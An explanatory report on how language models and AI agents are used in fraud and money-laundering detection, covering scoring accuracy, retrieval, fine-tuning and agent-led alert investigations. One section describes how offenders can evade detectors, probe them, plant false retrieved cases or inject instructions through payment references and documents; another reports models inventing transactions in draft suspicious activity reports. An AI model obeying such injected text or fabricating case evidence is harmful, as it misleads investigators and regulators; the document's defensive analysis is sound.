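# Language models in fraud and money-laundering detection: how they classify risk, how they are evaded, and what review and monitoring can do

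## How banks screen payments and where language models are used

Banks and payment firms screen payments for fraud and money laundering. Fraud is taking money by deceit, as when a thief pays with a stolen card number or a caller posing as bank staff talks a customer into a transfer. Money laundering is moving the proceeds of a crime through accounts until the money looks honestly earned. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). Laundering is harder to measure, but *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites a United Nations estimate of 2.1 to 4% of the world economy.

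Firms have screened payments for years with hand-written rules and statistical models. They are now adding language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and generate an answer to a prompt. *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) reports that HSBC and Google Cloud announced one such project in June 2026. Most of these language models run after an older and much faster system has already screened the payment.

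### From payment to report

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant International, a payments group whose businesses include Antom and AlipayHK, screens card payments. Each payment triggers one scoring request. Software gathers the payment details, the recent histories of the user, card and device, and a precomputed summary of the user's connections to other users. Fetching the histories typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A model then takes about 47 milliseconds on average to turn these inputs into a risk score, a number that a firm compares with a threshold to decide what happens next. Another program combines the score with the firm's rules and returns a decision. The whole sequence has to finish within 250 milliseconds.

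The Ant International model is a transformer, the type of neural network also used for language models, and has about 7 billion parameters. It is not a language model, because Ant International trained it on payments and it returns scores, not sentences. JPMorgan has built a similar model from up to 400 billion "tokens" of card, bank-transfer and wire data, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud*. Shared terms such as "tokens" make the two kinds of model easy to confuse, and a headline about AI catching fraud may well be about a payment model.

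When a case needs a person's judgement, the rule or score produces an alert, which flags a transaction or account for investigation. Nearly all laundering cases are handled this way because investigators work after the fact and on a longer history of transactions, as *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) explains. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the council of US federal bank supervisors (FFIEC), sets out the American procedure under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). An alert can come from software, an employee who noticed something odd, or a police inquiry. An analyst first decides whether to close the alert or escalate it, a step called triage. Investigators then gather the account records and the bank's information about the customer, search the news, and write a recommendation. A senior employee or a committee makes the final decision on whether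 to file a suspicious activity report, which a firm must send to the authorities when it suspects financial crime.

The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. These deadlines run from when a review finds the activity suspicious, so an alert can wait in a queue for some time before either applies, although supervisors expect the bank to review it within a reasonable period. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a report. If the activity continues, the bank reviews the account again and files another report.

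Some engineers want money-laundering checks to run at the speed of card payments. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a prototype with a 200-millisecond time limit that scored 99% of test payments within 8 milliseconds, even in its slower runs. Faster scoring only delivers alerts sooner, and someone still has to investigate them.

### What the bank finds out afterwards

Cardholders usually complain when they see a purchase they didn't make. The bank then reverses the charge, and the payment is labeled as fraud. According to *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), this customer feedback gives card-fraud detection something close to a ground truth, but there is no good equivalent for laundering.

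Even fraud labels arrive late and have gaps. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) imitated the delay in a test on production payments by withholding each week's outcomes until two weekly cycles had passed. They also point out that when a firm wrongly lets a fraud through, the victim reports it, but when it wrongly blocks an honest payment, nobody can observe how that payment would have turned out.

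Money laundering often has no victim who would complain to the bank. The bank has to report suspicion but has no duty to confirm the underlying crime, and FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". The American Bankers Association complains that a bank typically hears nothing more after it files a report. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely learns of it promptly, if at all.

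Every accuracy figure for laundering detection depends on how the transactions were labelled. A model trained on past reports learns what investigators found suspicious, which may not have been laundering. Researchers can get true labels by generating artificial transactions and adding laundering patterns themselves, but *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* warns that the model may then only learn to find the patterns they added.

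### Why most alerts are false

Precision and recall measure how well a detector performs at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually fraud or money laundering, and recall is the share of all such cases that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold catches more crime but also flags more honest customers, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its detector has a recall of 90%, so it catches 900 of the frauds. It also has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. The bank's staff therefore get 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are real, a precision of about 8%.

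In general, if b is the base rate (the share of payments that are bad), r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Share of payments that are fraudulent | True alerts per million payments | False alerts per million payments | Precision |
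|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 82.6% |

The top row is plausible. Fraud made up around 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising european risk* (2025), though Cyprus is a low-fraud country. The bottom row resembles a research dataset. The test sample in *SR-Fraud* is 5.04% fraud because Tan and colleagues kept all the confirmed fraud but only some of the legitimate traffic. This is a sensible way to build a test, and they make no claim about production rates. Precision measured on such a sample would be a badly misleading estimate of precision on live payments.

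Since precision and recall both depend on the threshold, researchers often want one number for the whole range. They plot precision against recall at every threshold and take the area under the curve, the PR-AUC. A related measure, average precision, is easier to picture. Researchers go down the list of payments from the highest score to the lowest, note the precision each time they reach a fraud, and average those values. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random ranking gets roughly the base rate, which is 0.001 in the example above.

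A more familiar measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. It doesn't account for how rare fraud is, so it can be high even when most alerts are false. On a synthetic card dataset from IBM, Han and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.957 for an earlier model called PANTHER, but an average precision of only 0.07. Their own model had an AUROC of 0.997 and an average precision of 0.38.

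For firms that can intervene in only a fixed number of payments, a more practical measure is the share of all fraud that falls within the 0.5% of payments ranked riskiest. On synthetic data, the Ant International model placed 83% of the fraud in that group. On the company's live traffic it placed 30% there, compared with 7% for an older model built from decision trees. These are the company's own measurements, and most of the fraud in live traffic still fell outside the top 0.5%.

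The industry usually estimates that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. The Paypers (2026) repeats this figure in an October 2026 article about FIS, a banking-software company, which took it from 2023 research by Datos Insights. The article uses the phrase "false-positive rates", but the estimate makes sense only as the share of alerts that turn out to be false, since it is implausible that banks flag nine in ten honest payments. FIS was launching a product for working through alerts, so it had an interest in a high number. Still, in the worked example, 92% of alerts are false even with a detector that many banks would be glad to have.

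The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks, which in 2017 reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Neither ratio gives the share of alerts that were false, because several alerts can lead to one report, a closed alert may have been a missed crime, and a report can be right even if no one follows it up. The data are also old, and the Institute represents banks that want the rules changed.

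A card-fraud team can decide how many payments it can act on and choose those with the highest scores. An anti-money-laundering team has less freedom, because FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to the staff they have. A 2024 Bank Policy Institute survey found that one report takes an average of 21.41 hours of work, ten times the official estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. A bank that cannot simply cut the number of alerts can try to reduce the staff time each one takes, and language models look attractive for this purpose.

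### What a language model can do in the process

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) sorts the published systems by the job the model performs. The most direct job is classification, in which the model receives a transaction as text and returns a verdict. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), for example, the prompt shows the model some past transactions marked as fraud or not fraud and asks for a score from 1 to 5 with a brief reason.

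A model can also read evidence for an analyst through retrieval, which fetches past cases, policies or records and adds them to the model's prompt. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) give the model policy guidance, customer background, the reason for the alert and a map of related transactions. The model must cite its evidence and separate what supports suspicion from what contradicts it or is missing. The researchers then alter small details of the case and check whether the recommendation and its reasons change coherently.

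In other systems, a different model makes the decision and the language model only explains it in words. Gabani describes one such system for phishing messages, EXPLICATE, and observes that its accuracy in labelling messages does not show whether its written reasons direct a reviewer to the right evidence. This limitation matters more if reviewers are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

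The most ambitious use of language models is as agents, which complete a task in several steps by calling tools such as account look-ups or web searches. The FAA Framework, a research system for investigating card fraud, takes seven steps on average. Banks can already buy an agent launched by FIS.

### Why the language model usually comes second

The most obvious reason is speed. Tan and colleagues measured a conventional tree-based model at under a tenth of a second per payment. A single call to a commercial language model used as a simple scorer took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on average, which is three to six times the total time Ant International allows for a card payment. The calls took this long even though there was little to write, since the instructions for the team's own scoring agent allow one line of output and no explanation. Agents are about a hundred times slower still. In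 *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on corporate finance work, current models averaged 91 to 109 seconds on questions about a company's performance that required many tool calls. Fraud investigations also require many tool calls, although these questions were not about fraud.

Cost is harder to estimate. In *AI in financial crime prevention*, Ciobanu (2026) writes that staff at NOTO, a vendor of fraud-prevention software, expect the cost of running language models on every transaction to be "astronomical", but gives no figures. Nobody else seems to have published good ones. None of the 18 fraud and investigation sources that Gabani examined reported a cost in dollars per decision or a clean time per decision. (*SR-Fraud*, which reports timings, came out after he had closed his list.) The earlier example gives some idea of the saving, since a bank that sends only its alerts to the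 language model makes 10,890 calls per million payments instead of a million.

The common design puts a fast model first and calls the language model for alerts or doubtful cases. A language model that receives only what the first detector flagged can clear false alerts, but it cannot recover a fraud that the detector passed. If the detector catches 900 of 1,000 frauds and the language model correctly keeps 95% of those, the bank catches 855. The second stage has raised precision by clearing false alerts, but it has lowered recall from 90% to 85.5%.

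Speed may not remain a barrier to using language models. The timings in *SR-Fraud* come from models rented over a network, and they vary with the provider's load. When Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model of 9 billion parameters to run on their own machines, it detected fraud about as well as their full system and answered faster. Another option is to run the language model in advance. Gabani cites FLAG, a system tested on a graph of Alipay's size, in which a language model enriches account descriptions offline and a faster model does the scoring.

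### Who writes the record

The adversary is a person who wants a bad payment to pass screening. It may be a thief with a stolen card or hijacked account, or a launderer, who is often the bank's own customer or controls accounts in other people's names. It may also be a scammer who tricks an honest customer into making the payment, in which case the device, location and password are all genuine. The European Banking Authority reports that this last kind of fraud, the manipulation of payers, is increasing.

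Fraudsters and money launderers choose much of the information the detector uses. They set the amount, timing and recipient, and write the payment reference, the short free-text line sent with a transfer. They can pick the name on an account or a company, and they supply documents when they open the account or when an investigator asks. The bank controls the rules, the threshold, the model and its instructions, the record of past transactions, and everything it computes from that record, such as how many payments an account has made in the past half hour.

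Offenders can influence some of the data that the bank itself records. The bank collects data about the device, but the device may belong to the offender. No outsider can edit the transaction history, but an offender can fill it with weeks of harmless payments before making an illicit one, which Han and colleagues call account nurturing. The prompt in *SR-Fraud* includes a related warning that a compromised account can show a deceptively consistent history.

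A conventional model built on amounts, times and counts may not use the payment reference at all. A language model can read the reference, names and documents, and can detect things in them that a numerical model would miss. However, an offender can also use that text to address the model directly.

An adversary can use this control in three ways. Evasion means shaping a bad transaction or record so that the detector passes it. Launderers have long done this by keeping cash deposits just under the amount banks must report. Probing means sending trial transactions or records and using the responses to learn how a detector decides. Prompt injection means placing text in the data a language model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Tan and colleagues allow only a vetted set of transaction fields into the prompt and present them as data, and they acknowledge that this reduces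 the risk of injection but does not eliminate it.

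## How a language model scores a transaction, and how accurately

A bank stores a payment as a row in a table, with columns for the amount, the time, the type of card and sometimes several hundred other details. Conventional detectors use the row directly. Many are tree-based models such as XGBoost, which learn a long series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as whether the amount is above a certain value, and add up the results. A language model takes in only text, so software first has to convert the row into text.

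### From a table row to a score

The usual method is to put the transaction data into a text template. For a dataset of simulated card accounts, the template in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* might describe a female client in state 12 who holds one card, has a balance of 3,000 and has made nine transactions. Some public datasets have anonymized columns, so the template can only list codes and values, such as "C13: 0.000".

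The model breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A bank can turn this into a risk score in two ways. It can ask the model to write a number, for instance from 1 to 5. Or it can end the text where a label would follow, 1 for a bad transaction and 0 for a good one, and read the model's raw outputs for those two tokens without letting it write anything. If the outputs are z₁ and z₀, then

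score = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, scored payments this way at Visa. The score can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bank has many more thresholds to choose from than the four that a written five-point score allows.

Numbers lose information in the conversion. Visa's software turns 3.125 into 3125, and the model then splits that into "312" and "5". The number 31250, which is ten times larger, would begin with the same token. A language model has to learn the order of numbers from examples, whereas a tree-based model has that order built in.

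A single Visa record takes up 600 to 1,300 tokens, and many columns in a typical fraud dataset carry little information about fraud. Sending every column to the model costs money and can obscure the few that matter.

Fraud is rare, and a general-purpose model has no information about how common it is at a particular bank or what that bank counts as fraud. The model can easily flag far too many legitimate payments as a result.

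### Showing the model similar past cases

FinFRE-RAG, the method proposed in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, gives the model fewer columns and adds some labelled examples. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a quick Random Forest, another tree-based model, on past transactions. They rank the columns by how much each one helped and keep the top ten.
2. For each new transaction, software looks for past transactions with the same values in the categorical columns, such as card type. It adds these conditions one at a time, starting with the most important, and stops before it runs out of matches.
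3. Among the matches, it picks the 20 whose numerical columns are most similar. It first rescales every column to (value − mean) / standard deviation, so that large amounts do not drown out small counts. It then measures similarity by the angle between the two lists of numbers.
4. The template writes out the 20 cases, each with a sentence stating whether it was fraud, followed by the new transaction without a label.
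5. The model returns a score from 1 to 5 and a brief reason. A score of 4 or 5 counts as fraud.

In one example, a fraudster spent about $12 on a credit card and gave a Gmail address. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored the transaction 2 from these details alone, because small amounts and Gmail addresses are common. When its prompt also included the past cases, it scored the transaction 4 and cited five cases in which transactions with similar details had turned out to be fraudulent.

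The researchers tested six open models on four public datasets. CCF contains real European card payments from 2013, and IEEE-CIS contains 590,540 real transactions with 393 columns. CCFRAUD and PaySim are simulated. Fraud rates range from 0.13% in PaySim to 5.98% in CCFRAUD. The researchers drew 8,000 test transactions from each dataset and kept the original fraud rate.

They report F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold:

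F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores for three of the language models and for the conventional models. A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and low precision or low recall lowers the score. TabM is a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Model | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, transaction only | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
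| Qwen3-14B, with past cases | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3-12B, transaction only | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3-12B, with past cases | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, transaction only | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with past cases | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Random Forest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

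Without past cases, the language models were nearly useless. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B caught 5% of the fraud, and only 3% of its alerts were right, about the same as flagging at random. On PaySim, Google's Gemma 3-12B caught every fraud, but only by flagging nearly every transaction. Retrieving past cases raised Qwen's F1 score on IEEE-CIS from 0.04 to 0.62 and Gemma's on PaySim from 0.00 to 0.71.

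The specialised models still lead on every dataset. On IEEE-CIS, the most realistic of the four, TabM's F1 was 0.82 and the best language model's was 0.66. Of every 100 transactions TabM flagged, 12 were honest, compared with 36 of every 100 flagged by GPT-OSS-120B.

Some language models beat individual conventional models. For example, Gemma 3-12B beat XGBoost on CCFRAUD. XGBoost caught 92% of the fraud there, but only 32% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent, so a stricter threshold might have improved its F1. The inputs also differed, since the conventional models used every column and the language models were given ten at most.

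Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on performance. Asking for a yes or no instead of a five-point score lowered Gemma's F1 on IEEE-CIS from 0.59 to 0.33. Choosing the ten columns at random worsened the results of all three models tested, and adding more columns did not reliably help.

### How much of this is the language model's work?

The PaySim results raise a doubt about what the language model contributes. The test sample contained only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the retrieved cases were frauds, and for the other two, none were. With retrieval, each of the six language models caught 11 of the 13, a recall of 85%. A majority vote among the retrieved cases would have caught the same 11, but the researchers did not test this as a baseline.

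Gemma in particular tended to follow the majority label among the retrieved cases. This works well when similar transactions nearly always share a label, as in the CCF and PaySim datasets, but it would also let anyone who planted false cases in the store steer the score. The retrieved cases are more mixed in IEEE-CIS. Gemma 3-12B lost its lead there to Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS, which also weighed how the new transaction differed from the retrieved ones.

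The CCF results also depend on very few frauds, about 14 if the sample matches the dataset's fraud rate, so catching one more would raise recall by seven percentage points. PaySim is also flawed because its account-balance columns can reveal which transactions are labelled as fraud. The researchers advise putting more weight on the other three datasets.

All the models may look more accurate than they are because the test transactions were drawn at random. The "past" cases can therefore include transactions made after the one being scored, perhaps by the same thief. A real bank would not have those cases, and it would wait weeks for many of its labels.

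### Training the model on transactions

Another option is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled transactions. FinFRE-RAG tested this on three models. On the simulated CCFRAUD data, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 0.61 with fine-tuning and 0.51 with retrieval. On IEEE-CIS, fine-tuning did worse than retrieval for all three models, and GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 0.45 with fine-tuning and 0.61 with retrieval. The fine-tuned models raised fewer false alerts on IEEE-CIS but missed more fraud. The paper concludes that retrieval is the more practical choice for now.

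Visa's results suggest that this conclusion depends on how much data a firm has. IEEE-CIS has about 20,000 frauds, whereas Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on billions of labelled records. Because the cases they were looking for were rare, they kept all of them and only 3 to 10 times as many ordinary ones. They tested the model on later transactions and measured recall at the undisclosed false-positive rate that Visa uses in operation.

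The fine-tuned model had a recall of 38.3%, slightly higher than the 37.5% of the deep-learning model Visa has in production. The two models made different mistakes, and averaging their scores raised recall to 45.9%.

Visa does not disclose what the model was used to detect, so this may not be a fraud result. Dou and colleagues also warn that the absolute figures do not reflect real-world performance. XGBoost scored only 6.5% in the same test, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers treated merchant ID numbers as an ordered quantity, which makes little sense for a column with more than 50 million merchants.

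A language model's general training seems to help it interpret merchant names, because a model that has learned from ordinary text can infer something from an unfamiliar shop's name. When Dou and colleagues replaced the names with arbitrary IDs, which carry no such information, their model performed considerably worse. On merchants absent from the training data, their model kept 81.5% of its usual recall, compared with 68.0% for the production model.

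General training can also give a model assumptions that the bank's data do not support. Moving a payment into a higher amount bracket raised the model's score, even though the brackets had similar rates of positive cases in the training data. The researchers suspect that the model learned this association before it saw any Visa data.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to reproduce a given answer, so if a bank also wants reasons, experts would have to write thousands of them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* by letting the model write its own reasons and rewarding it when its verdict was right.

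For each online order, the model writes several answers, each with a list of risk signals, a list of reassuring signals and a verdict. A program rewards correct verdicts and, less heavily, the correct format. It then compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer for an order earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that order.

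Lin and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 4,900 orders from a Chinese payment company, about half of them fraudulent. They tested the models on 5,000 later orders, of which 9.6% were fraudulent, which they describe as close to the real rate.

A detector that flagged every order in this test would get an F1 of 0.175. All four commercial models that Lin and colleagues tried, which date from 2025, scored lower. GPT-4.1, for example, flagged 29% of the fraudulent orders and 28% of the legitimate ones. Before training, the Qwen3 models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and training roughly doubled this to about 0.35.

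The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter model flagged 79% of legitimate orders before training and 10% afterwards, while its recall fell from 84% to 43%. A 10% false-positive rate is still far too high for screening every payment. If fraud made up 0.1% of payments, as in the earlier example, the trained model would raise about 235 false alerts for each fraud it caught.

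These figures are hard to judge because Lin and colleagues did not test a conventional model for comparison. When they gave the models a list of known warning signs and asked for short answers, F1 stayed below 0.2, and they concluded that models need room to explore and reason. But because they made both changes together, the experiment cannot show which one caused the low scores. Training also made errors about the order more common in the largest model's explanations.

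### How the newest general models do

Most of the scores above come from small open models, partly because banks often need to keep customer data on their own machines. Two groups have tested stronger commercial models on real payment data.

Dou and colleagues gave 10,000 of Visa's transactions, a tenth of them positive, to models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked the models to score each transaction from 1 to 1,000 and supplied no past cases. Each of these models had a recall of zero at Visa's operating false-positive rate.

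The models did pick up some signal. Astra's average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.26 for positive transactions and 0.09 for the rest, and newer generations generally ranked transactions better than older ones. But a payment firm needs the top of the ranking to be almost free of honest payments. In a sample with 9,000 honest payments, a limit of 0.01% would allow no false alerts. Astra also used only 266 different scores for the 10,000 transactions, so many transactions tied. The zero rules the models out for this job as tested, but it doesn't mean they were guessing.

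In *SR-Fraud*, Tan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with CatBoost, a tree-based model, on production payments. They report results only as differences from CatBoost's. When Sonnet saw just the current transaction, its recall was 21.6 percentage points below CatBoost's and its precision was 8.0 points below. When it also saw up to 15 of the user's previous transactions and a summary of recent bursts of activity, its recall was 5.0 points above CatBoost's and its precision was 0.9 points below.

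Many fraudulent payments look ordinary until someone compares them with what the customer usually does, but a language model may not be the best tool for that comparison. A small neural network that processed each user's recent transactions in order improved on CatBoost's F1 by 1.4 points, nearly matching Sonnet's 1.8-point improvement, and took less than a tenth of a second.

The full SR-Fraud system did better by adding rules. Once a week, a language model reviews confirmed mistakes and suggests new rules, and an ordinary program accepts only those that pass a test against past outcomes. The rules can block a payment scored 3 or release one scored 4, but they cannot change the decision in clearer cases. With Sonnet, the system's F1 was 8.0 points higher than the original CatBoost model's. Compared with a periodically retrained CatBoost model, its F1 was only 3.8 points higher, which could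 be chance, but its 8.1-point gain in recall probably was not.

Tan and colleagues report that newer Claude and GPT releases did worse on their test, whereas Dou and colleagues saw improvement from one generation to the next. The two findings may be compatible. In Visa's comparison, Dou and colleagues measured how well the models ranked transactions, while Tan and colleagues' SR-Fraud blocks every transaction scored 4 or above. A new model could rank transactions better and still do worse at a fixed cut-off if it gives scores of 4 or above more often.

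### Models that learn from payment histories

If so much of the signal is in the history, a firm can train a model directly on transaction histories instead of ordinary text. In these transaction foundation models, such as the Ant International model described earlier, the tokens stand for parts of a payment.

In a small example from NVIDIA's *Build Your Own Transaction Foundation Model for Financial Intelligence*, software converts each card transaction into about 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 6,251, which is far more compact than a written description. A model with about 29 million parameters then learns from sequences of these tokens.

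This first stage of training needs no fraud labels. Han and colleagues distinguish two main approaches. In one, the model fills in hidden fields or predicts the next payment. In the other, it learns how different stretches of the same history relate. A firm launching a new service has few confirmed frauds, so *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) also trains its model on unlabelled histories and uses labels only to adapt it to a particular task.

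In NVIDIA's example, the trained model condenses each customer's history into 64 numbers, which become extra columns for an XGBoost fraud detector. Average precision rose by 41.76% relative to XGBoost without them. The data were synthetic and NVIDIA sells the hardware, so a bank should not count on a gain of that size. The arrangement is still sensible, because the bank can keep its existing detector and check whether the new columns help.

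Payment companies have built much larger versions. Revolut's *PRAGMA* (2026) handles fraud detection, credit scoring and product recommendations. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Revolut trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users, and the largest version has 1 billion parameters. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) predicts sixteen attributes of a customer's next transaction, including the merchant and the amount. Visa reports how well the model detects abnormal behaviour only as a ratio to the existing system's performance, so outsiders cannot compare it with other detectors.

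Smaller banks are starting to follow. Starling, a British bank, plans to train a model on more than 15 billion of its own anonymised transactions, according to The Paypers' *Starling, NVIDIA build AI model on UK sovereign cloud*. The bank expects to put the model into production in early 2027 and to use it first for fraud detection.

Money laundering is harder for these models to detect. PRAGMA processes one customer's history at a time, but a launderer may spread the money over many accounts, each of which looks normal on its own. *PRAGMA* leaves both money-laundering detection and the modeling of connections between customers to future work.

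## How AI agents investigate alerts, and how they have been tested

An investigator who suspects laundering often has to follow the money from one account to the next. This work is slow, and banks and software vendors now use AI agents for parts of it. Unlike a scoring model, which assesses a transaction once, an agent chooses what to look up next based on what it has already found. Vendors mostly advertise the staff time that agents save, but an agent can work quickly and still be bad at finding laundering.

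### What an agent does with one alert

The agent receives the alert with the transactions involved and the rule or score that triggered it. Torres and colleagues list three possible outcomes: the activity has an innocent explanation, the bank should keep watching the account, or the case needs a deeper investigation. To choose among them, the agent first collects the records an analyst would want, such as the customer's file, account history, login and device data, and earlier alerts.

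The agent then compares the activity with what the bank expects of that customer. According to The Paypers, the agent from FIS does this before it assembles the evidence, so that it can tell a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits kept just under the reporting limit. An agent from Hawk, a vendor of anti-money-laundering software, also checks whether the source of the money fits the customer's profile and traces the other parties as far as necessary. FinTech Global's *Hawk’s AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews* describes a case that began with a $500 transfer. The agent traced it to an account that took in cash and passed money to a wider network, which sent money on to Mexico and to a broker with no apparent connection to the customer.

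*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025; formerly *FAA Framework*) gives an example of how one step leads to the next in a card-fraud investigation. Someone uses a card 500 miles from the cardholder's home. One agent, the orchestrator, decides to check where the customer shopped over the past week. A coding agent writes a short program that pulls those payments from the database and plots them on a map. A vision agent examines the map and finds two clusters, one near the home and one near the suspicious payment. The orchestrator concludes that both places need a closer look and plans another step. It stops when no further inquiry seems likely to change its assessment. All of these agents are the same language model, GPT-5 mini, with different instructions.

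In money-laundering cases, the agent may also search the web for adverse news about the customer, such as fraud convictions or sanctions. It has to find reliable sources, make sure they concern the customer and not a namesake, and distinguish allegations from convictions. The search adds text written by strangers to the agent's prompt, and some of it may be misleading.

Finally, the agent writes up the case. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first tried simply giving GPT-4 and Claude 3 the raw case data and asking for a draft suspicious activity report. The drafts were coherent for simple cases, but when a case had several suspects and a long transaction history, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing. Investigators had to check and correct so much that they saved no time.

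Naik and colleagues divided the work among several agents. Software hides personal details before any text goes to an outside model. Specialised agents examine evidence such as locations, payment volumes and disputed charges. Another agent drafts the report, and a further agent checks the names, dates and amounts in the draft against the original records. A human investigator then edits the draft.

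### Who makes the decision

In two deployments from October 2026, the agents have very different amounts of authority. Starling's agent investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers (2026). The bank built the agent into its core banking software, so the agent can read account data directly instead of waiting for other systems.

Starling has not disclosed how much its staff review these decisions. Without human review, a wrongly closed alert would probably never be discovered. Starling has also not said whether the agent runs on an outside company's language model, how many alerts it handles, or how many of them are false.

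The missing information matters more because of Starling's record. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, fined the bank nearly £29 million for screening customers poorly against sanctions lists and repeatedly opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The Paypers reports that one failing was the lack of a formal method for testing and calibrating the screening systems. The fine covered the period up to November 2023, before the bank had the agent, and Starling may test its systems much better now.

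The FIS agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It only makes recommendations and cannot close a case until an analyst explicitly confirms the decision. Each statement it writes links to a source record, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, is deploying it. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* describes a similar product that needs an analyst's approval before it takes any regulated action.

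### How much time agents save

FIS expects its agent to cut the time for a first review of an alert by more than 90%, for a deeper investigation by about 98%, and for writing a suspicious activity report by more than 80%. These projections come from Amalgamated's comparison of its current way of working with what the agent should be able to do (FIS, 2026). More than a month later, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still presented the 98% as a projection. Genpact's claim of up to 80% less handling time is also a projection.

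The 98% figure also implies that the agent does more than gather documents. FIS cites an estimate that analysts spend 40 to 60% of their investigation time assembling data. An agent that took over all of that work would save 60% at most, so to save 98% it would also have to do nearly all the analysis. In an investigation that now takes ten hours, the analyst would have 12 minutes to read the case and decide whether to confirm the agent's recommendation.

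Naik and colleagues report that their system saves investigators around 61% of their time, but they based this figure on ratings and did not measure time. Six experienced investigators rated the system's drafts from 1 to 5, and their average rating for time savings was 3.06. The researchers divided this by 5 to get 61%. By the same method, a tool that received the lowest possible rating from every investigator would be reported as saving 20% of their time. The ratings suggest instead that the investigators found the drafts moderately helpful. Their average rating for completeness was 3.52, so a typical draft still needed some work.

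Apart from the projections and ratings, RegTech Analyst's *Hawk boosts Alviere’s AML efficiency and fraud detection* reports that Alviere, a financial products company, cut its average review time from about two hours to 45 minutes. Alviere used Hawk's earlier monitoring software, not the agent. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether the shorter reviews caught as much laundering as the longer ones.

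### How much crime they find

Shuster and colleagues directly measured how well FIA detects fraud, using two synthetic card datasets, Sparkov and CCTD, in which every payment has a known label. Merchants' names in Sparkov contained the word "fraud", which the researchers removed so that it would not bias the model. FIA investigated 500 payments from each dataset, half of them fraudulent. Its F1 score was 0.98 on Sparkov and 0.99 on CCTD.

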